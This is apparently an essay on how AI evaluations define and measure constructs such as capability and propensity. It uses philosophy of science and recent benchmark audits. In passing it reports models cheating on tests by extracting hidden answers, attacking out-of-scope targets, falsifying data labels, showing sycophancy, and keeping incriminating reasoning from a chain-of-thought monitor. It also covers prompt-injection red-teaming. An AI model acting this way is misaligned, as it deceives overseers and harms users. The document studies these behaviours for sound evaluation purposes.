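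Other behaviours don't separate the models in the same way either. In July 2026, AISI published rates of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as using shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 12.6% for Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. These rates are so similar that they would have given a reader little reason to expect that only Sol completed any supply-chain attacks.

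### Differences between paired prompts

Evaluators sometimes want to know what makes a model behave in a certain way, and not just how often it does. They can give it two versions of a prompt that differ in a single cue and subtract one rate from the other:

$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{cue}) - P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{no cue})$$

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can be measured as the difference between two rates. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 factual questions, then asks them again with a sentence in which the user endorses a particular wrong answer. The model gives that wrong answer to 24 questions without the sentence and to 60 with it, a difference of 18 percentage points. The evaluator subtracts the first rate because a model that doesn't know the facts will sometimes agree with a mistaken user by accident.

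Different patterns of switching can produce the same 18-point difference. The model might switch to the user's answer on 36 questions and never away from it, or it might switch to the user's answer on 50 questions and away from it on 14. To count the questions on which the user's opinion made the model less likely to agree, an evaluator has to compare the answers question by question.

The score also depends on how the evaluator words the cue. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper AISI published in April 2026, found that the phrasing of users' inputs affects how sycophantic models are. Two evaluators who express the same mistaken opinion in different words may therefore get different sycophancy scores from the same model.

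AISI made a similar comparison in its supply-chain simulation. When it changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs (12%) to 2 in 500, a drop of 11.6 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8.7 to 14.5 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop. Astra evidently responds to an explicit limit. This may reassure a company that always writes its limits down, but one that expects a model to infer them will care more about the 12% attack rate under the original instructions.

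A small difference can mean either that a model ignores the cue or that it already behaves the way the cue is meant to make it behave. OpenAI's confirmation policy reduced harmful outcomes by 10.8 points for Sol but only 0.4 points for Astra. Astra had much less room to improve, because its rate of harmful outcomes without the policy was already lower than Sol's with it. Evaluators therefore need to report both rates as well as the difference.

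### Worst cases found by attackers

A company worried about deliberate misuse may care more about whether anyone can make a model misbehave than about how it usually behaves. Adversarial testers search for inputs that cause misbehaviour, then report the worst result or the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

The security company Gray Swan ran a test of this kind for OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads while working. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI applies a similar rule in its own tests of long conversations, where a model succeeds only if it withstands every attack.

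Each score is defined for a given number of attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the formula for best-of-several scores applies here too. Gray Swan's figures then correspond to success rates of about 0.6% per attempt against Astra and 2.1% against Sol, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 45% for Astra and 88% for Sol. But Astra's 8.5% could also arise if attempts always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the others. More attempts would then make no difference. The success rate after a single attempt would help distinguish these cases.

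Testers also choose the attackers. For one test, OpenAI collected prompts that an attacking model had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it notes that those models were therefore expected to score lower. A newer model might do better on these prompts only because nobody has yet looked for its own weaknesses. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, to reduce any advantage that training might give Astra.

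Voudouris and colleagues object that adversarial tests don't measure propensities at all. Testers sample a tiny region of the possible situations, chosen because the model behaves badly there. Their results can't show whether a model does something only under contrived provocation or would do it reliably in many settings. This is a good objection to reading a worst-case score as a description of ordinary use. It is weaker against claims about what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker will look for those same situations.

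### Ratings by an automated grader

Developers often use another language model, with written instructions, to decide whether each run contains the behaviour, because people can't read tens of thousands of transcripts.

OpenAI did this when it compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 tasks that its employees had earlier given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it removed the last turn of the conversation and had each model generate a new one, with simulated tool responses. An automated monitor then rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting or answering. Severity 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

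Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73. The comparison changes with the threshold:

- From severity 1 upwards, the monitor flagged about 13.7% of Astra's results and 19.6% of Sol's, so Astra's rate was 30% lower.
- From severity 3 upwards, the rates were 0.063% and 0.135%, and Astra's was 53% lower.
- At severity 4, neither model received any flags.

Astra can therefore look somewhat better than Sol, much better or no different, depending on the threshold the evaluator chooses. The result also depends on how the evaluator weights the categories. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so an evaluator who considered that the most serious category would judge Astra less favourably.

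With behaviour this rare, a small number of grading errors can make a large difference. Let $p$ be the true rate of the behaviour, $d$ the share of real cases that the grader detects and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. The rate of flags is then

$$q = d\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless result in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false flags for each model. That would leave 7 real cases for Astra and 46 for Sol, a much bigger relative gap than the one OpenAI reported. Missed cases could have the opposite effect. The monitor relies on the chain of thought, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor detected Astra's serious misbehaviour slightly less than half as often as Sol's, the two models could have the same true rate.

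OpenAI treats its monitor's grades as evidence of severity, not as its definition. It reports that, outside artificial tests of the monitor, every severity 4 flag so far has been a false positive. Those flags can be false only if "severity 4" means something other than whatever the monitor labels severity 4. Its meaning comes from the written description, a broader misaligned plan. By contrast, the choice of severity 3 as the reporting threshold is a convention, and so are the scenarios and weights, as long as nobody claims that they represent some wider set of situations.

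Automated graders can also disagree about what a test item measures. For *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, one OpenAI model wrote more than 8,000 items and the range of propensity levels that each should accept. A later OpenAI model read the items and made its own judgment of the ranges. The two ranges matched exactly for only 30.5% of the items, although both ends were within one level for 83.2%. Swapping one set of ranges for the other could therefore change a model's measured propensity even if its answers stayed the same.

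### What a rate of zero shows

If a model never shows a behaviour in $n$ independent runs, its true rate in those scenarios may still be above zero. The largest rate that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behavior never appears in 500 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would produce about 6,000 cases in a million similar tasks.

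Results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, show that a short test can easily miss rare behaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo then ran 20,000 more tests in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing, so its true rate under that prompt is probably below 0.015%. Apollo nevertheless doesn't regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested.

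More runs of the same scenarios can't show what a model does in different ones. AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, but it noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. OpenAI gives a similar warning about Astra's score of zero on the hacking test, which covered only two planted services. Astra never attacked the off-limits target in that test, but it attacked out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs in AISI's simulation, which supports OpenAI's warning.

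## What supports the view that a construct only summarises outcomes?

If a construct only summarises outcomes, GPT-6 Astra's very different results in OpenAI's hacking test and AISI's simulation don't conflict. Each rate describes what happened under one procedure, and nobody needs to find a single "propensity to attack" that both tests measured.

On the strict version of this view, a construct claim covers only the outcomes an evaluator has recorded. On the broad version, it may also cover tests nobody has run yet, provided it mentions only tests and their results. The intervening variables of MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) fit the broad version because they abbreviate general laws. Using a construct to predict next month's scores is consistent only with the broad version.

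### Settling disputes by procedure

Suppose a company agrees to pay a developer if the developer's model passes at least 90 of 100 named programming tasks, with one attempt at each. If the model passes 88, the company owes nothing, and the developer can't claim payment by arguing that the model is still good at programming. If the contract instead required "strong programming ability", the two sides would be left arguing about what the phrase means. A regulator applying one rule to many developers has the same reason to name a test.

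A procedure settles disputes only if it covers every detail that affects the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman considered how to measure a moving street car with a ruler. He asked whether he should run and jump on from behind or let the car pick him up in front, and whether the ruler's material would now matter. AI evaluators face similar questions about prompts, tools and retries. OpenAI and AISI got very different attack rates for Astra from the same kind of simulation, so a procedure that specified only the simulation would have left room for dispute.

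This is a good reason to write definitions by test results into contracts and rules, but a weaker reason to think that "programming ability" means passing the 100 tasks. The company chose those tasks because it hoped they would predict how the model handles the company's code. If the model passes 95 of them and then fails at that work, the company owes the money but can still say that the model doesn't program well enough.

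It is also unclear what counts as a procedure. Bridgman included "paper-and-pencil" operations such as calculation. The physicist Henry Margenau objected that operationalism becomes trivial if symbolic and mental operations count, and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures do. Fitting the Rasch model to a table of answers is a paper-and-pencil operation, so an evaluator could call the resulting ability "operationally defined". But the Rasch equation may not hold for the AI models she tested, so a number produced by a fixed procedure may do more than summarise outcomes.

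### Deleting the construct

If a construct is shorthand, an evaluator should be able to delete it without losing any predictions. *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, by the philosopher Carl Hempel (1958), starts with an easy case. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is a useful rule, but it has exceptions, since some woods sink and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better rule is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is lower than the liquid's. Replacing "specific gravity" in this rule with "weight divided by volume" gives the same predictions.

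Hempel turned this into a general argument, which he called the theoretician's dilemma. A theoretical term that serves its purpose connects some observable facts with others, so a law that connects those facts directly could replace it. If the term doesn't serve its purpose, there is no reason to keep it. Either way, science doesn't need the term. The psychologists Hull and Skinner had already raised the same worry about hidden links between a stimulus and a response.

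The argument works well for a simplified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Take two benchmarks, A and B, that both have a slope of 1, and let B be one unit harder. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are a model's scores, Epoch's equation implies

$$\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}=e\,\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

where $e$ is about 2.72. Capability has dropped out, but the new equation makes every prediction about the two benchmarks that the old one made. Even the capability numbers have a translation. Because WinoGrande sets the scale, a model's capability is another way of writing its predicted score on that benchmark.

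#### Craig's theorem

Some theoretical terms have no such translation. For example, a theory of reasoning might claim that every model that passes test A can reason, and that every model that can reason passes test B. This theory doesn't define reasoning, because it leaves open whether a model that fails A and passes B can reason. But its only consequence for the tests is that every model that passes A also passes B, so an evaluator could replace the theory with that sentence without losing any observable consequence.

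The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that any theory meeting two conditions can be replaced by one that contains only observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences. The original theory's vocabulary must be divided into observational and theoretical terms, and a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the terms, the axioms and valid proofs.

In Craig's construction, a machine lists everything that follows from the original theory and crosses out every sentence containing a theoretical term. The remaining sentences could serve as the new axioms, but a reader might have no way to tell whether a given sentence will ever appear on the list. Craig therefore wrote the first remaining sentence once, the second twice with "and" in between, the third three times, and so on. Repeating a sentence doesn't change its meaning, but a reader who sees one repeated fifty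 times only has to run the machine up to the fiftieth remaining sentence and compare the two.

Hempel points out that Craig's result is useless in practice. The new theory always has infinitely many axioms, even where a few would do, and Craig said that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Someone must also have the original theory before the machine can list its consequences. The theorem supports the broad summary view only on the point that theoretical terms add nothing to what can be deduced about observable results.

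#### Predictions that nobody can deduce

In reply to the dilemma, Hempel argued that scientists also use theories to make inferences that are probable but not certain. His example is a toy theory of white phosphorus. In the theory, white phosphorus has five signs: it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. Each of the five signs also occurs in other substances, so the theory does not imply that a thing with all five must be phosphorus.

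The only sentences about observable results that can be deduced from this theory are logical truths, so Craig's method turns it into a theory with no empirical content. But a chemist who finds all five signs in a sample will reasonably conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and keep it away from warm air.

A defender of the summary view can answer that the chemist could do without the concept of phosphorus and learn directly that things with these five signs catch fire. This works if she has seen such things in warm air. But suppose she checked one batch of samples for the five signs and watched a different batch burn. She then has no sample for which she recorded both the signs and burning, and she can connect the two only by assuming that both batches contained the same substance.

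Hempel's example shows that Craig's axioms can't replace a rule for making predictions, but it doesn't show that the rule has to refer to something hidden. If the chemist wrote her method of inference as a computer program, someone could describe the observations it takes as input and the prediction it gives as output without mentioning phosphorus. In the same way, an evaluator can describe Epoch's index as a rule that predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones. The defender still has trouble explaining why anyone would have chosen either rule over countless others without first supposing that the signs belong to one substance, or that the benchmarks draw on one capability.

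#### What a Ramsey sentence keeps

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a less drastic way to remove theoretical terms, which keeps a theory's structure and drops only its special vocabulary. *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the method as replacing each theoretical term with a variable, then putting "there is something such that" in front. For the small theory of reasoning, the result is "There is a property $X$ such that every model that passes A has $X$, and every model with $X$ passes B."

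A Ramsey sentence has the same observational consequences as the original theory. It no longer mentions reasoning, but it still asserts that some property links the two tests. Hempel concluded that a Ramsey sentence avoids hypothetical entities only in its wording.

The strength of the Ramsey sentence depends on what counts as a property. If any property will do, $X$ can be the property of passing test B. The sentence is then true whenever every model that passes A also passes B, and someone who holds the broad summary view can accept it. If $X$ has to be something inside the model that causes it to pass, the sentence could be false even if the same models pass both tests. Ramsey's method doesn't determine which reading is right.

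The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took a theory's Ramsey sentence to be its factual part. He thought the rest of the theory was a convention about words, which was to apply the theoretical term so that the theory comes out true if some property plays the role described. On Carnap's account, two evaluators who accept the same Ramsey sentence can differ over "reasoning" only in how they use the word.

#### Which terms are observational?

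All these methods assume that somebody has already separated observational terms from theoretical ones. Carnap admitted there is no sharp line between them. The philosopher David Lewis suggested counting a term as theoretical if a given theory introduces it and as observational if people understood it beforehand. In AI evaluation, "gave the answer 42" is a safe example of an observational term. "Cheated" and "deleted data that the user would have wanted to keep" are ordinary phrases too, but a grader has to interpret the model's behaviour before applying them.

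Craig's theorem holds wherever the line is drawn, as long as a mechanical procedure can tell which side each term falls on. But the theorem supports the summary view less if the "outcomes" already contain judgements about intention or harm. Hempel later doubted the general picture of theories that he had used in this essay. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes him as saying in 1969 that it was "misleading in several respects", though "not strictly untenable".

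### Are ability and difficulty circular?

Voudouris and colleagues argue that many of the numbers evaluators report only summarise outcomes. They don't hold the summary view themselves, since they think models have capabilities that evaluators should measure. Their criticism is more useful to defenders of the summary view because it doesn't depend on a general doubt about unobservable properties.

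They compare a benchmark score with an attempt to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. A tester dips eight indicators into the tea: glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. She notes whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether each person flinches. Five of the eight respond, so she reports that the tea's temperature is 62.5%.

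Her figure has some value, because hotter tea will set off more indicators. But a different set of indicators would give a different figure, and once all eight respond she can't tell hot tea from hotter tea. On the summary view, "62.5%" can mean only that five of these eight indicators responded, which seems right. But the example persuades readers partly because they know that tea does have a temperature, which the indicators track badly. So although the example is a good reason not to mistake a score for a measurement, it does little to support the claim that there is nothing to measure.

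She could also learn more by testing more cups of tea. If she tests hundreds and finds that the chocolate melts whenever a hand flinches, but sometimes melts when no hand does, and that the other indicators can be ordered in the same way, she can work out from a count of five which five indicators responded. The counts then rank the cups from cooler to hotter, though still not in degrees. Researchers using item response theory look for a looser version of this order, in which any given model is less likely to pass harder items.

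#### The charge against item response theory

Voudouris and colleagues extend their criticism to item response theory when evaluators use it without a theory of the tasks. They say that difficulty is then whatever the systems fail on, and ability is whatever predicts success. Two items could have the same difficulty for different reasons. Evaluators also can't work out from the difficulty estimates how to write a new item of a given difficulty.

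The definition isn't completely circular, because the equation can fail to fit the results. Nguyen and Fithian's data covered 26 models and 228 tasks, or 5,928 model-task pairs. A Rasch model would have to account for the results with 254 numbers, one for each model and one for each task. A good fit isn't guaranteed, so an evaluator who finds one has learned something about the models.

The criticism does hold against explanations. If "hard" means only that most models failed an item, then "the model failed because the item was hard" explains nothing. An evaluator can avoid this circularity with an account of difficulty that doesn't depend on the test results. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from research on human memory, in which people memorise items while being interrupted by distractors. Psychologists' theory predicts that the task is harder when the distractors are the memory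 items in a different order than when they are in the same order, so the difficulty has a basis other than people's failures. METR's human task times also avoid the circularity because they don't depend on model results, although they don't show that whatever makes a task slow for people makes it hard for models.

#### Does a score depend on who else took the test?

Voudouris and colleagues also object that estimates of ability and difficulty shift when an evaluator adds stronger systems or removes weaker ones. They say a system's capability can't depend on which other systems the evaluator tested.

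Rasch claimed the opposite advantage for his model. Where it fits, a comparison between two items doesn't depend on who took them, and a comparison between two test-takers doesn't depend on which items they took. To see why, take two items with difficulties $b_1$ and $b_2$, and look only at what happens when a model of ability $\theta$ passes exactly one of them:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass 1, fail 2})}{P(\text{fail 1, pass 2})}=\frac{e^{\theta-b_1}}{e^{\theta-b_2}}=e^{\,b_2-b_1}$$

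The model's ability cancels out when we compare two items. If item 2 is one unit harder than item 1, about 73% of the models that pass exactly one of them will pass item 1, whether the models are weak or strong. Few very weak models would pass either item, so an estimate based on them would be noisier, but it would be an estimate of the same value. Similarly, when we compare two models on the items that exactly one of them passes, the split depends only on the gap between their abilities, not on any other model.

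Some of the shifting is therefore harmless, because it only moves the zero point of the scale. Suppose an evaluator sets the average ability to zero and has three models at −1, 0 and 1. If she adds a much stronger model at 4, the average rises to 1, and resetting it to zero moves the original three to −2, −1 and 0. The gaps between those three models stay the same.

The objection is much stronger where the Rasch model doesn't fit. Suppose one item is a coding problem and the other is a question about a photograph. Of the models that pass exactly one item, 80% of those trained heavily on code pass the coding problem, compared with only 30% of those trained heavily on images. The coding problem is then easier than the photograph question for the first group but harder for the second, so its estimated difficulty depends on how many models of each kind the evaluator included.

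Epoch's index underrated Gemini models and overrated several Claude models on the image benchmark GeoBench, which fits this pattern. If Ho and colleagues had left out the Gemini models, GeoBench would probably have looked harder. To that extent, Voudouris and colleagues are right about the index.

Whether an ability estimate only summarises outcomes can therefore depend on how well the equation fits the data. If it fits badly, the estimate only describes how one group of models performed on one set of tests.

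### Scores that are made of their parts

Some constructs do only summarise outcomes. Suppose a firm needs one model for coding and translation and rates candidates by a weighted average of the two scores. Model A gets 80 for coding and 40 for translation, and Model B gets 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 55. If translation counts for 70% of the total, B leads by 57 to 52. Neither ranking is a mistake about the models, because there is no hidden "office ability" that the weights could misrepresent. The firm can still choose weights that don't suit its work.

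Psychometricians call this a formative model, because the parts form the construct:

$$C=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on part $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In a reflective model, the direction is reversed, and the scores reflect an underlying property $\eta$:

$$x_i=\lambda_i\,\eta+\varepsilon_i$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the property affects each score, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers all other influences on that score. Socioeconomic status is the usual example of a formative construct. Losing a job lowers a person's status because income is part of status, but a drop in underlying status does not cause the job loss.

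An evaluator using a reflective model has reason to drop a benchmark that hardly correlates with the rest, as a poor indicator. But in a firm's formative index, the same benchmark may be the most important part, because no other part covers the same work. Dropping it would change what the index means.

A reflective model also makes claims that the data can contradict. If a single property accounts for all the correlations among four benchmarks, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and the second, then

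$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

A formative model allows any pattern of correlations. If these products differ by more than chance, evaluators should reject the idea that a single property underlies the four scores.

Correlated scores are weaker evidence for a general capability than uncorrelated scores are against it. Developers with large budgets can improve coding, mathematics and translation together, so scores on the three would rise together across models even if each model used separate skills for them. The common factor would be real, but it would describe differences between developers rather than an ability inside any model. Someone who holds the summary view can therefore accept the correlations without inferring a general capability.

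### One concept for each procedure

The main problem with the summary view arises when two tests share a name. Suppose a model scores 90% on one reasoning benchmark and 40% on another. Most evaluators would suspect that at least one of the benchmarks is misleading. But if each benchmark defines its own concept, the gap gives them no reason for suspicion, because the two scores measure different things and so can't conflict.

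Bridgman accepted this consequence for length. People measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and he held that two sets of operations, strictly speaking, give two concepts, which should have separate names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel objected in 1966 that this would lead to an endless supply of concepts of length and temperature and would defeat the aim of a simple, unified account of nature. In AI evaluation, running one set of puzzles with five prompts, four harnesses and three limits on the number of attempts would produce sixty concepts of reasoning.

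Bridgman held that scientists may keep a single name for two procedures if they give the same results, within experimental error, wherever both apply. He thought this agreement justified sharing the name only on practical grounds. In the 1950s, psychologists developed a looser practice, convergent operationism, in which several procedures together served as a provisional guide to one concept.

Grouping tests in this way makes the concept easier to use, but it is inconsistent with the strict summary view. Suppose an evaluator says that if a model takes test A, it can reason if and only if it passes, and says the same of test B. Hempel showed that such a pair of rules implies a factual claim, that any model that passes A will also pass B if given B. This may be false of a model that has so far taken only A. A defender of the broad version can accept the claim, since it mentions only tests and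 results.

Deciding how much agreement is enough is harder. If test A correlates at 0.7 with test B, and B correlates at 0.7 with test C, A and C may still be uncorrelated. An evaluator who groups tests that correlate at 0.7 would then have to give A and C the same name because both correlate with B, or leave one of them out.

Two procedures can also agree by accident, and sometimes they share no range where anyone could check whether they agree. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood faced this problem in the 18th century, because his kilns were too hot for mercury thermometers. He measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, on a scale that started above the boiling point of mercury. Under Bridgman's strict rule, he had invented a new concept, and his readings couldn't be wrong about temperature.

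Wedgwood's contemporaries and successors didn't accept this. He used the expansion of silver to link his scale to Fahrenheit, and the conversion put his air furnace at 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to other figures on the scale. He argued that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and that the little extra fuel needed couldn't account for the enormous rise in temperature that Wedgwood's figures implied. Daniell could make this argument because people knew how to heat and cool things, and roughly what adding fuel does, even at temperatures where they had no reliable thermometer.

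AI evaluators can look for similar connections between benchmarks. If giving models more time to work raises their scores on two reasoning benchmarks, and adding irrelevant details to the questions lowers both scores, evaluators have more reason to use one name for both than a correlation alone would give them. These experiments still involve only procedures and results, so a defender of the broad summary view can use them too.

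But suppose two benchmarks have always ranked models in the same order, and then a new model does well on one and badly on the other. The rule of grouping tests by agreement implies only that the two should no longer share a name. To find out which benchmark has gone wrong, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as whether the answers to one of them were in the new model's training data.

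## Where do definitions by test results fail?

If a test battery defines a construct, its results can't be wrong about that construct. Yet evaluators often say that their own tests have given wrong results. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of two coding benchmarks, and METR has published three time horizons for one model while warning readers not to rely on any of them. In most of the cases below, evaluators' conclusions about a model differed from what the definition implies, so they must have assumed something that the definition leaves out.

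### Faulty test items

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, measures software engineering with tests that programmers wrote for other purposes. It uses issues that people had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of an issue and the code from before the fix. It is not given the tests, and it solves the problem only if its code passes all of them.

Some of these tests rejected good code. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presents such reviews as a way to avoid underestimating or overestimating what models can do.

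By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, and in another 18.8% they checked for functions that nobody had requested.

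One problem is to make a diagram-drawing program display type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name. A model that makes the program display the hints correctly will still fail if it gives its function a different name, because the tests stop with an import error. By the benchmark's definition, such a model hasn't solved the problem, but OpenAI's reviewers concluded that it had and that the test was at fault.

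The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best reported score. But models do pass some flawed problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software, and the hidden tests required that parameter. A model that remembers the parameter's name can therefore pass where a model that writes a working fix without it fails.

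OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems for closer review. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

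The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, the best model must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could do so because OpenAI also counts a problem as broken if its tests are lax enough to pass an incomplete fix. Broken problems can therefore both raise and lower the same score, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it.

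The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set that judged 15–24% of the problems unsolvable. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that roughly 30% are broken, since a broken problem may still be solvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

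Other benchmarks have the same problem as coding benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. If ability were defined by those results, a program that never acts would have some ability to handle airline bookings, which it clearly doesn't.

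OpenAI says it wants failures to reflect "genuine model limitations" and successes to reflect complete and valid solutions. This assumes that whether a fix is correct doesn't depend on the test results. Correctness is a property of the code, so the assumption doesn't require anything hidden inside the model. Someone who holds the summary view could define a correct fix as one that passes review by engineers, rather than one that passes the tests. But engineers make mistakes too, and if their verdict defined a correct fix, nobody could overturn it later by showing that the code crashes in use.

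### Cheating, and tasks that run out

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon, the length of task on which METR expects it to succeed half the time, depends on what METR does with such runs:

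- If they count as failures, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. If this procedure defined the horizon, Sol's horizon would be 11.3 hours. But METR says that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

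If a model steals the answer during a run, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly. Counting the run as a success or a failure means assuming one or the other. Discarding the run avoids that assumption, but when METR discarded such runs, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR also concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research work, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore judged the horizon result against a view of Sol's capability that didn't come from the tests that define the horizon.

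Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR to someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots. Such a person would question the scale. Like the tea example, this comparison is persuasive only if there is something to measure, which proponents of the summary view dispute.

Even when models don't cheat, METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so horizons of 71 or 270 hours come from extending a curve past all the data. A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and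 METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects this sensitivity to a few tasks.

METR also found that a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model does better. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data to count every task under 15 minutes as passed, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. Failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

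If the 50% horizon defines capability, the model with the improved record is less capable than the one with the original record. A defender of the summary view can reply that the horizon is a poor summary, because a summary of successes shouldn't fall when some failures turn into successes and nothing else changes. This reply doesn't appeal to any property behind the results, so the case is less of a problem for the summary view than it seems.

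The same limit applied to another time horizon in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the post's 37 benchmarks, so the results no longer showed clearly where its success would begin to fall. The post therefore added ten invented benchmarks with longer human times to get a rough estimate, and the procedure would hardly have produced an answer without them. The post gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour and notes that AISI's figure, measured only on mathematics, is 30 minutes. The range is so wide that this agreement gives the estimate little support.

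### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. The score reflects how efficiently a model plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of the same model on the same games with two different harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
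|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

The harness affects both Astra's score in such games and how much that score depends on the reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to max more than triples the score, although Astra does better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. In the Provider Adapter, effort makes almost no difference.

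OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In the official harness, Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and it could no longer see its earliest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

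The strict summary view handles these results well. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. Both of Astra's scores can be right, and a mistake arises only when someone reports a score without the procedure that produced it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

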